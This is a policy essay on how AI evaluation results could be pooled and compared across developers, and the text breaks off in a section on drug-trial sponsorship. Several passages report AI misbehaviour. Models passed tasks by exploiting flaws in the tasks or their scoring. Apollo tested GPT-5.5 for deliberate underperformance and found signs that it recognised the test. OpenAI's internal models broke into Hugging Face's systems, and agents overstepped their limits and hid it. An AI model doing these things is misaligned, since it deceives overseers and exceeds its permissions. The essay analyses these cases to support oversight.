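Averaging 25 runs instead of five makes a score steadier but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. Majority voting, in which the model answers repeatedly and its most common answer counts, usually raises the score. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used 64 votes per question for its o1 model and eight for o3. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If ties are settled by a coin toss, its majority answer will be right about 71% of the time with eight votes and 95% with 64. Using fewer votes for o3 would therefore have made its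 progress over o1 look smaller than it was.

The model's budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of multi-step cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so the higher score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

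Grading can also change a result. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in them or in the scoring, and discounting those successes cut the estimate to about six hours. Two evaluators could run identical tests on GPT-5.4 and get estimates that differ by about a factor of two because only one read the transcripts.

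All of this can happen without bad faith. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic. A fault might spoil three of ten planned runs, and nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them.

A shared harness makes scores comparable, but it may understate what a model trained to work with different tools can do, so it isn't obvious that every developer should use the same one. OpenAI suggests choosing the set-up to suit the claim being tested. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or set of harnesses for all of them. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount.

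This seems right, so a pool should keep different kinds of results separate. A government worried about cyberattacks needs the highest credible score for each model, even if the harnesses differ, but it shouldn't rank developers on those scores. OpenAI's example of a shared harness, its own open-source program Codex CLI, is less neutral because OpenAI's models have presumably had the most training with it. A body would do better to use the same two or three harnesses, from different makers, for every model.

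### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response theory treats a score as the product of two unknowns: the ability of the model and the difficulty of the test. In its common form, the probability of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

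For example, two tests might each have a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 1.5. Model A scores 73% on the first test, and Model B scores 50% on the second. The formula gives A an ability of 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. It gives B an ability of 1.5, so B is the stronger model despite its lower score.

That calculation requires knowing how difficult each test is, which can't be worked out from only A's score on one test and B's on the other. B's 50% is equally consistent with a strong model taking a hard test and a weak model taking an easy one. Some models must therefore take both tests. Suppose Model C scores 73% on the first and 38% on the second. C's ability is the same on both, so the second test must be harder, by 1.5 units according to the formula.

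One linking model isn't much to rely on, though. C might be unusually bad at the kind of work in the second test, or its developer might have run that test in a poor harness. If C should have scored 50%, the second test is only 1 unit harder than the first, and A and B are equally able.

A pooling body could reduce this problem by choosing several linking models from different developers and running them on every test it can obtain, always in the same harness. Models with downloadable weights would be suitable because no company can alter or withdraw them, and the body wouldn't need anyone's permission to run them. The models would have to be good enough to pass some of the hardest tasks, or the body would learn little about how difficult those tasks are.

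### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The research became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind paid for the original research and employed two of its five authors, so a company whose models appear in the index helped to design it. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* describes the index as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights, and the code behind the original paper is public.

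The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable.

Benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes, so the same rise in percentage points can represent very different amounts of progress. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

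Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for each model except the two that fix the scale. For example, it has published values of 147.1 for OpenAI's o3 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and 144.6 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The 2.5-point gap equals about two months of progress at 14 points a year, the rate Epoch found for the best reasoning models. The overlap between the intervals doesn't settle whether o3 was better, because a mistake about one test's difficulty can push both estimates in the same direction. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a revised method that lets Epoch compare models directly. An official should ask for that comparison rather than try to infer it from two separate intervals.

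Even a well-calculated interval leaves out some sources of error. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that the results they took from outside sources generally used different harnesses for different models. If one developer always reports results from an unusually good harness, its models will look more able than they are, and the interval won't reflect this. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges a similar problem with selective reporting, which Epoch dilutes by adding scores from its own runs and from independent leaderboards.

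The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho, Denain and colleagues admit is false. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted, but they did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Some Gemini models did the reverse. A specialised model can get a low value despite being excellent in its own field. That may not matter to a customer choosing a general assistant, but a government might need to know about a model that excels only at biology. A pool should therefore keep a separate scale for each kind of risk, even if it also publishes a general one.

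A high index value doesn't mean a model is good enough for a given job, either. In Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

Epoch treats a rise in score from 100 to 110 as equal, in theory, to a rise from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a serious problem for claims that progress is speeding up, because stretching one part of the scale could create or remove the acceleration. It matters much less for rankings, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order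 of the models.

### METR's time horizons

METR avoids the problem of linking tests by using the time people take on a task as the measure of its difficulty. It then estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, which is the model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats the time horizon as another application of item response theory and contrasts it with Epoch's index, which can include many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret. An official can probably make more sense of a time horizon of six hours than of an index score of 147.

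The two measures agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, on a logarithmic scale, for models they had not used to fit the relationship. Both measures are weighted towards tasks with clear right answers, so both could still be misleading about other kinds of task.

METR's estimates are more uncertain than its well-known chart suggests. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing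 one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on programming tasks therefore doesn't imply good judgment on research.

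The human timings also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for them. If METR's timings were off by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could really be four hours or 23. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's trend is therefore better evidence than its figure for any single model, although a pooling body would often have to advise on a single model.

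Changing the tasks also changes what the time horizon measures. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that an earlier revision slightly altered what it was estimating. METR re-tested models under the new set-up, and a pooling body should do the same whenever it revises a test. If it can't, it should mark the old and new scores as not comparable, as the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP does with ratings from different periods.

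### A common format for results

These corrections require knowing how each evaluator ran each test. Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval coalition launched in February 2026, is a common format and public database for this information. An entry can record the score, how the evaluator calculated it, whether the evaluator was the developer or a third party, and settings such as the prompt and the limit on response length. It can also hold item-level data. Converters translate the output of several popular testing programs into the format, so evaluators don't have to fill in forms by hand.

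*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, presents the database's results to readers alongside descriptions of the tests. It reconciles names, since sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". It also specifies what broad claims cover. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced section of one version of that test. Each card shows whether a reader could repeat the result, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores differ between set-ups or reporters. A plain-language view for policymakers replaces a list of missing settings with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

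The team applied the cards to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that most of the fields were empty. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of agents, which act over many steps, every entry lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. In 180 cases where both a developer and a third party had reported a result, third parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers supplied none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the team looked for.

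The database may make reporting look worse than it is, because developers sometimes describe their methods in the prose of a system card, where the converters may miss them. The people behind the cards also want others to adopt the cards, and one of these people has received funding from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others. Still, a pooling body would have much the same trouble as the converters, because it can't compare thousands of results efficiently if someone has to search a long document for the settings behind each one.

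Cross-checks are also rare, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties, but in 94 of the 181 groups (52%) where several organisations had reported the same metric. The threshold isn't adjusted for sampling error, so some of the disagreements are probably due to chance, especially on short tests. A pool could instead use item-level data to calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

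### What government institutes have agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has since narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what members agreed after meeting in San Diego in 2025.

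Members agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and give uncertainty estimates. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, including the effort made to draw out the model's abilities. Members also want tests to cover different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another. This matters for pooling because two developers could both report that their safeguards held, even if one had tested only in English.

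The members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much evaluators should share when sharing might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. They also left open how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. With these questions unsettled, ten governments can all endorse transparency and still produce records that no one can combine. The UK, which coordinates the network in 2026, committed to leading work on more detailed best-practice documents that year. These would help most if they specified the fields in a record.

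### What pooling cannot repair

Once models pass nearly everything in a test, no statistical method can recover much information from it. In the formula above, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, raising ability from −1 to 1 lifts a score from 27% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference of one or two questions in a hundred, which ordinary noise would hide.

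Faulty questions make combining results even harder. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Unless a statistician adjusts for that ceiling, the formula will rate every model that reaches it at about 2.6 units above the test's difficulty, however good the model is, and progress will seem to stop.

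The replacement for an unreliable test can be unreliable too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained that scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. Pooling item-level data can help find such tasks, for instance by showing which tasks strong models fail more often than weak models do, but someone still has to repair them.

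Models that behave differently when tested are a harder problem. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered 100% of the questions correctly on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In comparison runs where high scores did not threaten its release, the figure was 0%.

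GPT-5.5's good behaviour may well be genuine, but pooled results can't show how much of it depends on the model suspecting a test. Results from other developers won't help if their models also suspect tests. If a model behaves better only because it recognises tests, an analysis using item response theory will count the improvement as part of the model's underlying quality. The body pooling the results can at least record how often each model showed signs of suspicion and avoid treating two equally good safety scores as equivalent when one model suspected a test far more often.

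### The minimum record

Asking for everything would probably fail, given how little of the existing documentation evaluators fill in. A shorter compulsory record, drawing mainly on OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report and on the gaps in *Evaluation Cards*, would need the following for each result:

- The exact model version and reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on.
- The kind of claim the result supports: the most the model can do, a comparison, or the strength of a safeguard.
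- The version of the test, its language, and the tasks the evaluator attempted, with a reason for each omission.
- The harness and tools, with the limits on tokens, time and cost.
- The number of attempts at each task and the rule that turned them into a score, such as an average or a majority vote.
- The grading method, and the score before and after the evaluator disqualified any successes.
- The result of every attempt at every task.
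- The number of refusals, and what the evaluator found when checking for leaked answers and signs that the model recognised the test.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether they registered the plan beforehand.

The body could keep sensitive fields confidential, such as tasks about weapons or the details of an unreleased harness, and publish only that it has them. If the body doesn't have a field, it could still accept the result as a warning sign to follow up, but should leave the result out of any comparison that depends on that field.

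## Cases in which AI results have been pooled

Several organisations have pooled test results from more than one AI developer, though none has published such a detailed record. Some had unusual access but could publish little of what they saw. The terms these organisations accepted explain much of what their reports include and leave out.

### AISI's trends report

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the closest thing to a working pooling body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, combines two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. AISI ran most of the tests itself, so developers mainly had to let it send tasks to their models, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. It usually gave each model ten attempts at every task and recorded the success rate on each, so it holds item-level data on models from many developers.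 Most of the proposed bodies would have no guarantee of collecting such data.

The public got much less detail. AISI combined the results, did not label models or companies, and withheld details of its most dangerous tests. It said it wanted to show broad trends, not compare developers. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so officials may have seen comparisons that the public has not.

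Many of AISI's charts use lines that track the best score so far. Suppose six models, in order of release, score 20, 45, 15, 50, 25 and 60. The line goes 20, 45, 45, 50, 50, 60. It can never fall, so the models that scored 15 and 25 don't affect it. A reader who sees only the line can't tell that the average score is about 36 or that some developers are far behind. The best score also tends to be partly luck, like the best of a developer's ten runs.

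For dangerous abilities such as hacking, it arguably makes sense to track the best score across models, because one capable model can be enough to cause harm. The best score would be misleading for safeguards, since attackers can choose the weakest model. AISI did compare individual systems' safeguards, without naming the systems. Its experts took ten minutes to get around one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a system released six months later. A line showing only the best result so far would have stayed above seven hours even if attackers could break every later release in ten minutes.

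AISI also found that basic, widely available attacks worked on some very recent systems. It attributes such differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. Publishing the missing names would therefore put pressure on the companies that had made the least effort. AISI tells developers what it finds so they can fix the problems, but without the names, their customers can't take the results into account.

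Parts of AISI's method probably make models look less capable than they are. AISI often couldn't fine-tune the models (train them further), and it didn't always build a harness to suit the model. When it spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 points. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. This makes the early models look better than they were and progress look slower than it was. AISI discloses all of these problems, so readers can allow for them.

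The results also dated quickly. The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling in roughly eight months or less. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and the next two models it reported on were ahead of that trend. ITPro also explains that AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable. Without the limit, models passed so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon, so the limited results understated what the best models could do.

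AISI planned to publish regular editions, but its list of posts included no second one in late November 2026. It had instead published many shorter assessments, which do name models. In September, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also worked with its American counterpart on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed another Chinese model well below the leaders.

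These posts are more useful to someone choosing or regulating a particular model. But most cover one model or one kind of risk, so readers would have to piece together a wider comparison from tests that AISI ran at different times. AISI already has the data and could publish this comparison in a second trends report.

AISI has its own interests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report partly as a way to highlight the institute's "world-leading technical work". AISI also relies on developers' goodwill for early access, and it announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind a week before the report came out. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. It has never said that these relationships are why it leaves out names, but a public ranking would probably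 put some of them at risk.

### METR's assessment of four companies

AISI's report was about models. In November 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies, including how they use AI internally, and to combine the assessments into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot covering the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. The process had five steps:

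1. METR negotiated an agreement with each company.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones.
4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
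5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have withstood a determined effort to stop them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives more detail about the evidence. METR set the models eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and used six benchmarks, four of which it had built itself. It also made a chart of incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved, drawn from system cards, METR's tests and private reports from companies. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its limits and how much it had tried to hide this. This chart is the part of the project most like the pool governments need. But each company chose which incidents to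 report, so a company with a long list may simply have been more forthcoming.

METR had needed approval for some of its earlier evaluations, but the companies had no right to approve the public report. This was a significant improvement, because a company that disliked the conclusions could no longer block them at the last moment. The companies received a draft for information only, though METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

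As another protection, any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that it had left. METR names four participants, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. According to METR, the unmarked redactions removed some interesting supporting details but nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about which omissions mattered.

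METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced both the silent-exit rule and its reluctance to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims is normal editing, and it creates a bias only if METR was more lenient with equally weak claims that flattered the companies. METR doesn't discuss whether it was.

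METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This may be the compromise that would most limit a pooling body's usefulness. METR was in a good position to compare the four companies because it had studied them all over the same period, and a government would presumably want to know if one was much less careful than the others.

Comparisons would not have been entirely fair, though, because the companies were not equally open. Anthropic had let a METR researcher spend three weeks inside the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have detected the attempt quickly if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Anthropic's monitoring was the most thoroughly tested of the four, so a reader could easily mistake it for the worst. METR has since tested OpenAI's monitoring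 systems too. A pooling body could avoid penalising openness by comparing companies only on tests they had all faced, and by publishing a list of those each had declined.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's next major assessment looked at one company, Anthropic, in much more depth. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

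Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the information Anthropic supplied, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys, and internal documents on research done by AI. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

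METR analysed this material independently, but most of it came from Anthropic. The main measure of progress was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate of a doubling therefore depends on the company's record-keeping as well as METR's analysis, and nobody can compare it with an equivalent estimate for OpenAI or Google.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information but couldn't change METR's overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

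Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

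The argument about risk is reasonable, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to any competitor. But a company protecting its trade secrets would remove much the same information, so outsiders can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety. Anthropic also had more than usual at stake, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

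In a statement that appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers can't weigh this evidence themselves or reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR thinks ideal.

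Losing the details matters more here than it would for a simple measurement, which a second evaluator would probably have reproduced. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team. Another group of experts could well have read the same evidence differently.

The redactions also make the results harder to pool. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew the unreleased models only by codenames that differ from the ones Anthropic uses internally. Unless Anthropic reveals which model is which, nobody else can match the scores with later tests of the same models.

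When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it judged the redactions justified on balance and found that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A pooling body could check redactions routinely, since someone who has seen the missing text can at least say whether the stated reason for removing it is true. In a later review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to leave non-public evidence out of that report.

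These reviews show that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public. An evaluator that needs the company's approval to publish is in a much weaker position, because the company can suppress the evaluator's conclusions as well as its evidence. SecureBio works for Anthropic and needs its approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

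The unredacted report still exists, so a government adviser could in principle read it even if the public can't. Zvi endorses a suggestion that Congress use its legal powers to obtain it. An advisory body without such powers would have to persuade Anthropic to share it.

### Rivals testing each other

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models without an outside evaluator. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in a separate post. Both relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

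Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to get around their safety training.

A competitor has the skill to design difficult tests and a commercial reason to find faults, which should offset the usual pressure to go easy on the developer. However, OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish a verdict on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Relations between competitors can also break down. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to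 its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms of use.

The two companies did not design their tests to produce comparable results. Anthropic could compare OpenAI's models with its own on Anthropic's tests, but those scores can't be compared with scores from OpenAI's tests. The choice of tests clearly mattered, because Claude models did either especially well or especially badly on OpenAI's scheming tests, depending on which of those tests OpenAI looked at. A pooling body could improve on this by having every developer run its tests on every other developer's models. With four developers, three rivals would test each model, and one unfair set of tests would stand out.

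The results were also slightly out of date when the companies published them, because each had since released a newer model that the other had not tested. Both said their newer models had improved, but readers again had to rely on self-reported results for those models.

### What developers share in private

The Frontier Model Forum already has several features of a pooling body. It is permanent, and its members include most of the largest Western developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another voluntarily, but Felstead found very few public details about how the agreement works.

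Private sharing lets a developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards warn its rivals without also telling attackers, and the developer may be more candid when customers and regulators can't see what it shares. But nobody outside the Forum can tell how often members exchange warnings. The Forum could fix this fairly easily, without revealing any vulnerability, by publishing how many warnings members had shared, what kinds of problem they concerned, and how many members had contributed.

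Members would also struggle to combine their results. In its report on outside assessment, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such assessments often differ in aims and methods, and that a lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The Forum is well placed to agree on a common format, perhaps building on the work of the international network of government institutes. But as an industry association, it has little reason to publish anything that would make one member look worse than another.

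### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar promise. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

METR had tried this kind of work twice. It first spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors. Then, in the summer, its staff and researchers from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even on site, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were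 often unreliable.

The main dispute since then has been about publication. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were afraid of leaking trade secrets. A few days later Anthropic announced terms that were considerably more generous, at least for METR. As CNA describes them, evaluators fall into three tiers:

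- Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

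Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. How much this protects readers will depend on how those redactions are defined. The November assessment, a separate project in which Anthropic could remove anything non-public, showed that little evidence may survive even when the evaluator is free to publish its conclusions. Much the same could happen here if the definition lets Anthropic redact anything useful to a competitor.

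*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, decide for themselves how to present their findings, and say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. It also recommends that developers give a specific reason whenever they refuse access. These terms would remove much of the uncertainty that surrounds METR's earlier reports. Two of the paper's co-authors, Alejandro Tlaie and Anka Reuel, have also argued elsewhere for more independent assessment.

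Developers still choose which evaluators to admit. This matters more when evaluators share an office with the people they assess, because the evaluators may come to like those people and adopt their assumptions. Anthropic could also move an evaluator to a lower tier or decline to promote it, although nothing suggests that it has used the tiers to reward favourable reports.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies doesn't by itself pool their results. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff might notice that both companies have the same weakness, but they would presumably need permission from both to publish any detailed comparison. If developers want embedded evaluators to detect industry-wide problems, their contracts should let evaluators tell a pooling body which weaknesses they have seen in more than one company.

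### How the cases compare

| Case | Who produced the data | Comparison between developers | What the public can see | What developers control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends report (AISI) | Mostly AISI | Possible for AISI, but not for readers | Trends, without names | Access to models |
| Four-company pilot (METR) | METR and the companies | Possible in part, but METR avoided it | Joint conclusions and approved details | Non-public details and silent exit |
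| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed (METR) | Mostly Anthropic | None, as it covers one company | Conclusions and a minority of the best evidence | Any non-public information |
| Cross-company tests (PYMNTS) | Each company's rival | Only within each company's tests | Named results | Access and some safeguards |
| Private sharing (Felstead) | Forum members | Unknown | Almost nothing | Everything |
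| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic (CNA) | METR, using internal systems | Only with work at other companies | Findings, under the promised terms | Choice of evaluator and narrow redactions |

AISI has the most independent and comparable data, since it ran most of the tests itself on models from many developers. It could be much more open without any new access. If naming current models would damage its relationships with developers, it could name them after, say, a year, when the scores would matter less commercially. Where a safeguard had failed, it could wait until the developer had fixed the problem or withdrawn the model. Researchers could then check the trends, and developers would know that a poor result would eventually come out.

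METR's problem is harder to solve because the companies own the information it relies on. Its two reports suggest that how much redaction weakens a report depends heavily on the subject. In the four-company pilot, which dealt mainly with misbehaving agents and the safeguards against them, METR judged that few of the redactions affected its conclusions. In the assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing, most of the best evidence had to be left out. A new pooling body would probably do better to start with incidents and safeguards, where developers can learn from one another, and leave research methods until later.

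All the cases also depend on which developers are willing to take part. Institutes can test open-weight models without permission and publish the results under the models' names. For closed models, the most revealing evidence comes from companies that choose to give evaluators access. A pool built from these sources would have the least evidence about closed developers that refuse to cooperate, which is one more reason to name the developers that decline.

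## How pooled industry data worked in medicine, aviation and finance

Long before AI, governments relied on data that companies supplied about themselves. Drug makers run trials of their own drugs, airlines share recordings of their flights, and banks used to estimate their own borrowing costs to set LIBOR, an interest rate used worldwide. In each case, outsiders eventually saw records that let them judge how far to trust the data. Nobody has comparable records for AI developers, so these older cases are some of the best evidence available.

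### Who pays for a drug trial

In 2017, Cochrane, a research network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in which Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for the results and low quality for the conclusions. Only four papers covered harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

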